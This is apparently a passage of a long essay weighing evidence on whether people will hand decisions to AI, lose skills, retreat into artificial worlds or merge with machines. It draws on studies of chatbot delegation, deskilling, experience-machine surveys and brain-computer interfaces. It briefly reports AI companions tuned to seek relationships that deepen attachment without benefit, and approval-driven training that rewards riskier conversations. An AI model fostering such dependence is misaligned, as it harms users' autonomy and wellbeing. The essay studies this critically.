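A couple buying a house might ask a machine to calculate the monthly payment on a loan of 300,000 euros at 4 per cent over thirty years. They have delegated the calculation but kept control, because they chose the question and any bank can confirm its one right answer (about 1,432 euros).

If a couple asks a machine which of two houses to buy, they delegate a judgement, because the machine has to weigh a garden against a shorter commute. They can overrule it, but they may not know how it weighed the two, so they have also handed over some control.

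If a couple tell a machine to look after their money, they may be delegating a goal. If they haven't decided whether the money is for early retirement, their children's education or a bigger house, the machine will decide. They keep little control beyond the power to take the job back. This goes further than giving a self-driving car a destination. People probably seldom delegate a goal explicitly. It is easier to give an instruction so vague that the system has to choose a goal before it can act.

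Software that acts without being asked makes people more likely to hand over decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, which Mediasat describes as always on. They check a user's connected email and calendar for changes she may have missed, and with her permission they can sign in to websites and pay for purchases. An agent that flags an overlooked email has already judged which emails deserve her attention. She still decides on every payment because she has to confirm it, but confirming interrupts her, and someone who got the agent to save effort has a reason to want to stop doing it.

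In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of how often people hand over judgements, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, that she was leaving moral judgements to the AI, and that she was letting it take actions that depended on her values. The ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

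Severe cases were rare: the most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and severe delegation of moral judgements or actions was even less common. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of use. Most people in this sample were handing over work, and those who handed over judgement tended to do so in the most personal parts of their lives.

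Some users asked a chatbot to write complete messages to a partner or relative, sent them word for word, and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,500 conversations. They treat this as a lower bound, because a person who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

The study gives only limited support to the idea that each delegation leads to a bigger one. When users left actions to Claude, the most common pattern was for them to return for instructions at each new decision rather than hand over increasingly serious ones. A substantial number did escalate, but a single conversation is too short to show what someone will delegate in three years. In a separate set of conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and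 late 2025. The data don't show whether people had changed or different people were sending feedback.

Users gave a thumbs-up to these riskier conversations more often than to the average one. This is fairly direct evidence for the motive premise, since it suggests that people like handing over a judgement at the time. It also gives a company that trains its models on users' approval a reason to offer more such conversations, whatever those users would think a year later.

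### Whether people lose the skills they hand over

Striking evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI routinely to help find adenomas. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after. Across 1,443 patients, the share in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

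Taken at face value, the results show that the doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate in three months, far faster than the exporter loses her French. If their skill had kept fading at that rate for three years, they would have been finding adenomas in fewer than 2 per cent of patients, which is hard to believe. Either the loss levels off, or something other than fading skill explains part of it. Doctors may have paid less attention when no software was marking the screen. The patients seen before and after may also have differed, because nobody assigned them at random. AI exposure was still associated with lower detection in an analysis that adjusted for patients' age and sex, but such an analysis can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

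According to a media release on Scimex, the researchers stress the limits of an observational design. Other doctors read the evidence on AI in colonoscopy more favourably. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls their results a "reassuring signal".

The same media release says that numerous trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with the AI on. A hospital that believed both findings would have good reason never to turn it off. If using the AI really is causing doctors to lose skill, that loss gives the hospital another reason to keep using it.

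Randomised trials address the problem of comparing different people before and after. In the first of three experiments, Liu and colleagues gave American volunteers twelve fraction problems and let half of them ask GPT-5 questions in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Volunteers who had had access to the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had worked alone solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

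That experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71 per cent against 77, among 585 people), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment used reading comprehension questions, and the gap among its 168 participants was 13 points (76 per cent against 89). The effect on performance therefore seems real, but the first experiment probably exaggerated it.

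How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the people who never had the AI. Those who had the AI but chose not to use it solved 89 per cent, well above the people who never had it. Neither of these last two groups used AI, so its absence can't explain the gap between them, and some of the differences in the experiment probably reflect who chose which way of working.

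Each session lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to do fractions. The people without AI had just worked through a dozen problems themselves, so they were better practised and perhaps more willing to keep trying. No one was paid more for correct answers. The trials show that brief help from AI can reduce effort and performance immediately afterwards, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasts even until the next day.

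Longer studies in schools found similar effects. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. The AI raised performance during practice by 48 per cent but lowered marks by 17 per cent on a later exam taken without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a second version of the AI, built as a tutor, largely avoided this harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* also analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that students spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less from them. This analysis compares problems by how easily AI could do them and whether students worked under supervision, rather than assigning students to groups at random.

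Other experiments found little or no harm. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a game with AI help scored higher while they had it. Without it, they did not do reliably better or worse than people who had never had it, but they rated their own success higher after playing unaided. If people tend to misjudge themselves like this, the exporter might not notice her French getting worse. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But people who find puzzles hard may be more likely to ask for help, so this comparison is weak evidence that the help harmed them.

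The best-known study of AI and thinking, by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab in 2025, supports weaker conclusions than its fame suggests. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals through the scalp, to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. *PAUSE* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity across networks involved in memory and attention, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered them poorly. The effects lingered when they later wrote unaided.

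Weaker activity during the writing is unsurprising, since ChatGPT was doing some of it, and doesn't show that participants had lost the ability to write unaided. Only the last session, when participants switched between using ChatGPT and writing unaided, offers evidence about lasting effects, and just 18 of the 54 took part in it. Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples. It was a preprint, and Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation in a comment on it.

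*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that AI's effects on people's unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive across studies, and tend to depend on whether the person or the machine did the thinking. This is consistent with the example of the exporter, who would have kept more of her French if the chatbot had only corrected her drafts. But nobody has yet followed people for the three years the example covers, so its monthly rate of loss remains a guess.

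### The objection from writing and calculators

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful because they would stop exercising their memories. The king may have been right about memory, since few people today can recite an epic. Yet literate societies can do far more than illiterate ones, and engineers who would struggle to do long division by hand can design aircraft. If handing mental work to tools has made people more capable for thousands of years, worrying about the latest example may seem odd.

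The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a deeper version of this objection in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about it too, looks up the address in the notebook where he keeps his information and goes there. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if she believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, he believed it before he looked. On their principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily count the same process inside the head as thinking.

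Butler's Erewhonian made a similar claim about pocketbooks, but Clark and Chalmers add conditions. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the information down because he had accepted it, though Clark and Chalmers weren't sure this last condition was essential.

If they are right, some apparent handover is closer to conversion, because the person has extended her mind instead of giving part of it away. The studies of unaided skill would then seem rather unfair, since testing Otto without his notebook would be like testing Inga under sedation. This objection is reasonable when the tool is as dependable as a brain, but a chatbot is less dependable because a company can withdraw it or raise its price.

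A chatbot can meet the first three conditions, since people carry it on their phones and many of them trust it too readily. It usually fails the fourth. Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself, whereas a chatbot that recommends one of two houses gives the couple a conclusion they had never reached. Without the fourth condition, the chatbot would count as part of its users' minds, but so would a persuasive salesman who always answered his phone count as part of his customers' minds, and hardly anyone would accept that.

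The usual reply to the argument from older tools is that those tools did not choose their users' goals. A calculator doesn't affect which sum its user needs, and Otto's notebook didn't give him the goal of going to the museum. This is a good reply where people delegate judgements and goals, but it doesn't answer the argument where they delegate calculations. Sharma and colleagues accept that someone who gains satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill but is no less able to act on her own values.

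The reply also needs a qualification, because people let others influence their goals long before AI, often sensibly deferring to priests, doctors and financial advisers. When people rely on an AI system for judgement, it resembles an adviser more than a calculator. Patients have some protection from doctors' power over them, since doctors receive long training in ethics and medicine treats patients' autonomy as a principle. The comparison with calculators gives no reason to think that an AI adviser would come with similar protections.

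AI also covers far more tasks than earlier tools did. Someone who uses a calculator still has to work out which calculation to do, so she gives up arithmetic but practises a harder skill. If a machine does that too, it is less clear what she would practise instead. The effect also depends on age. An adult who stops doing fractions may lose little, but Liu and colleagues point out that a child needs them to learn algebra.

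Some possible losses wouldn't show up in any test of ability. Pessin (2026), a philosopher at the University of Denver, expects a decade in which people gain new powers and lose parts of their humanity. She argues that friendship and forgiveness depend on getting to know a limited number of people slowly. Her essay offers no data, but the users who regretted sending a chatbot's words to someone they loved seem to have felt this kind of loss, even though they still knew how to write a message themselves.

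### Why convenience favours separate machines

There is strong evidence that convenience leads people to hand tasks over to machines. Hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots within four years, and most of them could easily have declined, although some now use AI because their employers expect it. The evidence is strongest for calculations and other routine work. It is weaker for judgements, which people clearly do delegate but in a small share of conversations, and weakest for goals, where the products are new and there is little data. People might therefore stop handing things over while they still decide what they want done, or they might continue until individuals, and eventually whole societies, have little influence left.

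Convenience provides hardly any support for conversion. An implant might save people from typing. Someone who consulted an AI fifty times a day and saved five seconds each time would gain about 25 hours a year, and some people might accept a minor operation for that if it were as safe as a dental filling. But the implant would face the same kind of competition as the navigation implant, since people could speak to their phones instead.

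Losing a skill doesn't push people towards implants either. Once the exporter has forgotten her French, she needs a translator she can rely on. An implant that restored her French would let her go back to writing the letters herself, a job she was glad to give up.

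## Pleasure, company and life in artificial worlds

Pleasure looks like a stronger motive for conversion than convenience. Someone who wants a letter translated can leave the work to a server, but she has to feel pleasure herself, so whoever sells it has to reach her brain. A film does this through her eyes and ears, and an electrode could do it directly. Faggella argues that the wish to feel better will lead people into artificial worlds, and eventually to redesign their own minds.

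### Faggella's argument

The argument in his two essays for Emerj has six steps.

1. People act to change how they feel.
2. Ordinary life satisfies this wish unreliably.
3. AI-made experiences fitted to one person will satisfy it more reliably.
4. Most people will therefore spend most of their lives in such experiences.
5. Those who control the computers will gain power over them.
6. Rivalry will then push people to alter their own drives.

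The second step comes from everyday disappointments, such as a boring television programme or music that fails to quiet a busy mind before bed. Faggella imagines "closing the human reward circuit", so that a person feels what she wants when she wants. A virtual world could keep each task just difficult enough to absorb her, and simulated people could admire her for finishing it. She could have friends there with no wishes of their own. He expects that 19 times out of 20, someone who wants to relax, learn something or be entertained will choose an experience made for her alone.

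By then, according to Emerj, users would depend entirely on whoever owned the hardware. The owners could disconnect them, or make the poorer ones play games that produce training data. A mild form of this dependence already exists. In August 2025 OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, and users who had grown attached to it protested until the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired it again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

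The argument concerns handover until its last step, which predicts conversion and relies on a different motive. Faggella thinks a country full of people absorbed in private worlds would be too weak to look after itself, and that rivals with better-designed drives would overtake it.

### Beetles and beer bottles

A supernormal stimulus provokes a stronger response than the natural thing for which the response evolved. Faggella's example is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles because the glass resembles a female in colour and texture. He adds that the beetle came close to being endangered, which seems to be an exaggeration. Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, the biologists who described the behaviour in 1983, reported seeing six males on bottles, which isn't evidence about the whole population. They also found that a beetle stayed on its bottle until somebody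 removed it.

Faggella counts pornography, social media and video games as supernormal stimuli for people. In the opinion piece *Irresistible by Design*, Mishra (2025) interprets chatbots as another such stimulus, because they offer unconditional approval that human friends can't match.

The beetle shows that an artificial object can be more attractive than a natural one, but not that it can satisfy, since the beetle never succeeds in mating with the bottle. Psychologists distinguish wanting something from liking it, and a supernormal stimulus can increase the wanting without increasing the liking. Faggella accepts that today's digital products are addictive without being fulfilling, so his third step requires future products to be fulfilling in a way that his present examples aren't.

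People can notice that a habit is bad for them. Nir Eyal, who writes about habit-forming products, told Emerj that companies have a selfish reason to help people control such habits. He argued that Apple and Google offer features that limit phone use because customers like them, just as carmakers fitted seat belts years before the law required it.

### Would people enter the experience machine?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. She would choose two years of experiences at a time, and while inside she would think they were real. Nozick expected people to refuse the machine. He thought they want to do things, not just to experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything humans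 have made.

Philosophers long treated this refusal as a refutation of hedonism, here the view that only pleasure and pain make a person's life go well or badly for her. It also directly challenges Faggella's first step. If people would turn down a perfect machine, then they want something besides a change in how they feel, and better headsets may never persuade them to live in artificial worlds.

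Experimenters have since put the offer to real people. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave first-year students either Nozick's scenario or one of several variations. Felipe De Brigard had reversed the scenario in 2010, telling 72 American students that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. He told a third that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and a third nothing about their real lives. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers asked American adults recruited online about a permanent place in a machine. He told one group that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own.

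| Scenario | Study | Chose the machine | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | Weijers, 2013 | 16% | 84% |
| Already inside, real life not described | De Brigard, 2010 | 46% | 54% |
| Already inside, really a prisoner | De Brigard, 2010 | 87% | 13% |
| Already inside, really a rich artist | De Brigard, 2010 | 50% | 50% |
| Choosing for a stranger who has spent half his life inside | Weijers, 2013 | 55% | 45% |
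| Permanent place for oneself | Weijers, 2018 | 42% | 58% |
| The same, with family and friends already in machines | Weijers, 2018 | 68% | 32% |

De Brigard and Weijers attribute much of this variation to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap it for the other. Only about 10 per cent accepted, although chance should have left far more of them with the reward they liked less. The bias may be stronger with Nozick's machine, because a person would be giving up her whole life, which is much more familiar to her than a new mug.

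The bias can't explain everything. If De Brigard's students had simply preferred whatever they already had, nearly all of them would have stayed in the machine, but about half chose to leave, except in the version where their real life was in a prison. The often-repeated figure of 13 per cent choosing reality comes from that version, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives it without mentioning the prison. Each version had only 24 participants, so each student accounted for about four percentage points.

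Weijers's experiments give a better idea of the size of the bias. Support for reality was about 40 points lower when people chose for the stranger than when they considered Nozick's original offer. Rewording the offer to remove distractions accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and supposing that the stranger had already spent half his life inside for another 12. Status quo bias therefore explains perhaps 12 to 24 of the 40 points, depending on how much of it disappears when people choose for somebody else.

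Status quo bias makes people's choices about Nozick's experience machine unreliable evidence of what makes a life good. But a forecast must account for the bias, because someone who avoids the machine only out of distrust of change still avoids it. Once she was used to the machine, the same bias would keep her there. It therefore matters a great deal whether people face one leap, as in Nozick's scenario, or many small moves that each come to seem normal before the next. None of these experiments tested a series of small moves.

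The rise from 42 to 68 per cent when family and friends have already gone in suggests that one person's decision to enter could encourage others, because each departure would make reality lonelier for those who remained. But the respondents were answering a questionnaire about a flawless machine, and they were told to ignore their duties to others. Some of the students in Weijers's earlier experiment had refused the machine because of their responsibilities to other people, and customers for a real product would still have such responsibilities.

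### Artificial company

AI companions let researchers study what people do when someone makes them a real offer, although the product is much cruder than Nozick's.

In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. They randomly assigned people to use it by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among people who used them heavily. In every group, people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less.

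The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but participants decided how long to talk. The trial therefore can't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people talked more. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it didn't test whether having one was better than having none.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues had more encouraging results over shorter periods. They found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In one study the benefit recurred each day for a week. This is decent evidence for Faggella's third step, at least when the alternative is being alone.

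In a later, longer study, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with 3,532 people, adjusting the AI's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship. Relationship-seeking versions made people more attached and more inclined to want AI companionship in future. Moderately relationship-seeking versions appealed most, and stronger ones put people off. The researchers found no benefit to users' psychological or social health after a month of extensive use, yet users kept wanting the company. This is closer to the beetle's situation than to a closed reward circuit.

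Many people have tried artificial company, but far fewer rely on it. Common Sense Media, a non-profit group that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025. It found that 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once and 13 per cent used one daily. About a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, but 80 per cent spent more time with their friends. In a survey by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute the same year, 19 per cent of adults said they had chatted with an AI designed to act as a romantic partner. The fourth step, in which most people spend most of their lives this way, is still very far off.

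### Headsets and virtual worlds

People have shown much less interest in immersive virtual worlds. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Horizon Worlds, Meta's social virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users. The company had hoped for 500,000 by the end of the year. Meta's division for headsets and smart glasses lost about 19 billion dollars in 2025. The price of headsets only partly explains the low interest. In a 2023 survey of American teenagers by the investment bank Piper Sandler, 29 per cent owned a headset, but only 4 per cent of those owners used it daily.

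Virtual worlds on ordinary screens are far more popular. Roblox, where people play in worlds built by other users, had about 150 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, who spent an average of nearly three hours a day there. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) cites Second Life, an older virtual world, as a place where people find meaning in simulated experiences. These cases support the claim that an artificial world can hold people's attention, but they count against Faggella's picture of isolation, because much of the attraction of both worlds is that other people are in them.

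The worlds that Faggella has in mind hardly exist yet. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, could generate an explorable world from a written description, but the world stayed consistent for only a few minutes. Weak sales of today's headsets therefore suggest that few people want heavy equipment with thin content, but they don't rule out demand for a better product.

### China's limits on human-like AI

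A government can also intervene before a product becomes absorbing. China's rules on AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before children used AI for emotional companionship. It also required providers to watch for signs of dependence and step in when they found them, and prohibited them from designing a service to replace users' social contact.

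The ban on designing for dependence affects what companies can build, whereas users can easily dismiss a reminder. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents ahead of the rules. It is too early to tell whether their users went back to human company or found another chatbot. Faggella had suggested that governments might tax or ban purely escapist technology, or limit the time people spend on it.

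### From absorbed users to altered brains

If artificial worlds eventually work as well as Faggella expects, a woman who can feel calm, admired and loved in them whenever she likes has no obvious reason to want an electrode in her brain. (Aubrey de Grey, who researches ageing, makes a similar point about satisfied desires.) If the worlds don't satisfy her, she has a reason to look for something stronger, but she also had less reason to move into them.

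Faggella answers with the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to drift back to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. Artificial worlds would be better than ordinary life but still wouldn't keep people happy, and users would conclude that their brains were at fault. This answer is coherent and fits the trials of AI companions reasonably well, since people in them wanted more of something that hadn't improved their lives.

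This argument doesn't lead all the way to non-biological minds, though. If the problem is that the brain returns to its old level of happiness, a drug might fix it, as Faggella allows, and a person on a drug still has a biological brain. People already take medicine to weaken their appetite, a drive that modern products overstimulate. In a November 2025 poll by the health policy organisation KFF, about 18 per cent of American adults said they had taken one of the new appetite-reducing drugs, though some took them for diabetes.

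People may also be more willing to change their brains than to move into an artificial world. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of participants would enter the experience machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences and left them in the real world, and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their abilities. If these answers are any guide, people don't need to get used to artificial worlds before they accept brain alteration, and Faggella's steps might happen in a different order or without the artificial worlds.

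Stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly, through electrodes, is the closest we have to his last stage. *Wireheading Done Right* says that mice able to stimulate themselves this way neglect food and sleep. People with such electrodes feel compelled to use them when they are suffering, but can leave them alone when they already feel well, which is roughly what one would expect if contentment removes the motive. The essay also warns that minds absorbed in a single pleasure would lose out to more productive competitors. It proposes a brain in which each kind of pleasure makes a different kind easier to feel, so that a person is driven in the morning, inventive in the afternoon and restful at night.

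Both that essay and Faggella's therefore rely on competition. Faggella imagines soldiers who rarely get bored and citizens with superhuman drives for work and focus. Generals and employers might want people to have such drives, but someone who has spent years in a world designed to please her probably wouldn't choose them for herself. She has also stopped competing, so competition would mostly affect people who stayed outside. A government worried about idle citizens could more easily ration the artificial worlds, as China has begun to do with artificial company, or let machines do the citizens' work than redesign what people want.

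## Status, competition and the wish to keep up with machines

Competition can push people to do things they don't enjoy. A worker who dislikes a new tool may learn it anyway, because her employer could otherwise hire someone who has. If competition has the same effect with brain implants, people could keep moving towards non-biological thinking even if they were comfortable, well entertained and afraid of surgery.

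### The enhancement game

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on having more of it than others do. The economist Fred Hirsch, who introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), observed that if everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better. First place in a class is purely positional, while a good memory is only partly so, because it helps its owner compete for jobs but also helps her find her keys.

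Suppose Ana and Ben want the same promotion, and each could have an implant that improves memory. The table gives Ana's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben abstains | Ben enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Ana abstains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ana enhances | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben abstains, Ana gets 4 by enhancing and 3 by abstaining. If Ben enhances, she gets 2 by enhancing and 1 by abstaining. Enhancing is therefore better for her whatever Ben does, and the same reasoning applies to him. Both have the operation, which leaves their chances of promotion unchanged and gives them 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if neither had enhanced.

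Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here because the implant's only value is the advantage it gives over the other person. If a better memory is also worth an extra amount, v, to anyone who has it, enhancing gives 4 + v when the other person doesn't enhance and 2 + v when they do. Each person will then enhance as long as v is greater than −1. If both do, each gets 2 + v, which is better than the 3 they would get if neither did only when v is greater than 1. The dilemma therefore exists only when v is between −1 and 1. With v = 2, both enhance and are better off, with 4 each. With v = −2, perhaps because the operation is dangerous, neither enhances.

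A person caught in the dilemma has a reason to vote for a ban that binds everyone, while someone for whom v is large would vote against it. Both might buy the implant, so sales figures alone can't show whether buyers wanted the world their purchases produced.

People care more about their relative position for some goods than for others. In a survey at the Harvard School of Public Health, published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people whether they would rather earn more than everyone around them or earn twice that amount but less than everyone else. About half chose the lower income. Respondents cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least in holidays.

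### What people think of enhancement

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young, healthy people which traits they would enhance with a drug. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. This difference disappeared when an advertisement presented the drug as enabling a person's real self instead of enhancing it.

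Employers reward memory and concentration, so people would be less resistant to enhancing those abilities to compete at work than to redesigning their drives, as Faggella proposes. But machines already supply plenty of memory cheaply, and people may be most resistant to the changes for which software is a poor substitute.

Enhancement can also lower a person's status. In *Human or Robot?*, Noah Castelo, Bernd Schmitt and Miklos Sarvary (2019) found that people saw someone who had raised her mental abilities above the normal range as more like a robot and less capable of emotion. They didn't see someone this way if she had used the same product to restore a lost ability. The prospect of seeming less human also made people less interested in enhancing themselves.

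This changes the game between Ana and Ben. Suppose v is 0 and the only enhanced person in the office loses 2 points because colleagues are less warm, but nobody minds once both have enhanced. If Ben abstains, Ana now gets 4 − 2 = 2 by enhancing and 3 by abstaining, so she abstains. If Ben enhances, she still does better by enhancing too. Both abstaining and both enhancing are now stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Social disapproval could hold back enhancement for a long time and then collapse quickly once enough people had enhanced.

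In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about a brain chip that would let people process information far faster and more accurately. Its March 2022 report found that 78 per cent would not want the chip and 20 per cent would. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use would be bad for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be good. Yet about 60 per cent expected people to feel pressure to get a chip if the chips became common. Many respondents apparently foresaw something like the dilemma in which people accept a device they would rather nobody had.

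Later in 2022, Sebastian Sattler and Dana Pietralla reported an experiment in which about 1,100 German adults read descriptions of a brain-computer interface that varied in its purpose and in whether it required surgery. Respondents preferred treatment to enhancement, and devices outside the head to devices inside it. More than half of Pew's respondents had likewise said they would find the chip more acceptable if it needed no surgery.

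All these people were judging products that nobody could buy, and attitudes like theirs have changed before. These attitudes are still a better guide to the first customers than a forecaster's confidence is.

### Firms and states

Ana can rely only on her own brain to compete, but a firm can buy whatever gets the work done. Its customers don't care whether an enhanced accountant or software prepares their accounts.

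*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within twelve months. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the code goes into use. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

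Output barely changed when the order was announced, so the announcement itself seems to have done little, except perhaps persuade developers to start using AI. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when she began using AI tools, and rose further as she used them more. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. He et al. prefer an estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the usage levels of April 2026. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, but neither was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of useful work, although the extra ones were larger than before and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes.

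The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of developers who reviewed them grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by software rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also commented on fewer of them. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, so the company had no obvious reason to slow down. It had asked for more code, and because people couldn't read the code fast enough, it handed much of the checking to software as well.

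Developers at this company could still decline to use the tools, and 113 of the 564 in the main analysis never adopted them. But Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI, according to He and colleagues, and the e-commerce company Shopify made using it well a basic expectation of every employee.

States compete for security as well as income, and they can compel people in ways that firms can't. In one of his essays for Emerj, Faggella compares the redesigned drives he expects with motor transport, which countries had to adopt to avoid being left behind on horseback. That pressure is real, but the example better illustrates handover, because armies replaced their horses with lorries rather than improving the horses.

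### The argument for merging with AI

Elon Musk and Sam Altman argue that AI itself will outpace people, so humans must either join with it or lose their influence. Musk sees the obstacle as how slowly people communicate with computers. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him as saying that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that his company Neuralink aims to give the brain a connection fast enough for people to live in symbiosis with AI.

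Hyperdimensional quotes Altman's 2017 fear that, without merging with machines, humans would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the program that starts a computer and hands control to the main system.) Its author shares this fear but hopes people will be able to opt out of merging, and doubts that market forces alone would let them. The essay also says that non-invasive devices, or even a better screen, might be enough.

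Investors have put substantial sums into this idea. They valued Neuralink, which threads electrodes into the brain, at $9 billion in June 2025, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). The company initially aims to restore some independence to people with paralysis. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that the company plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030, so that they can communicate with chatbots faster than by speaking. According to the same report, Sam Altman has said he would not have anything implanted in his own head.

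Altman's company, Merge Labs, emerged in January 2026 with 252 million US dollars from investors including OpenAI. It hopes to connect with neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of implants in brain tissue, and says it is thinking "in decades rather than years". It plans to make medical products first and consumer products later, according to *Sam Altman’s Merge raises $367m to link brains and computers* in the Australian outlet The Nightly. OpenAI says in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that brain-computer interfaces will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI, which sounds more like convenience than a race for survival.

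Smaller companies are also trying to avoid surgery. Constantin (2026) reports in *'The pieces are finally in place'* that Bridge Neurotech raised 13.5 million dollars in October 2026 to read the brain with ultrasound. Another, Conduit, is training AI to turn brain signals recorded outside the skull into text.

Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, imagines a morning at Conduit in 2027 when she puts on a headband and looks at some plots. Every ten seconds a model works out what she seems to want, and a coding agent does it. She hopes that AI will then feel like an extension of herself instead of a colleague she is desperately trying to keep up with. As an employee she has an interest in that outcome, but even if she is right, the example mostly describes handover, because the model and the agent do the work and her plots would stay unfinished without the server.

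### Ten bits a second

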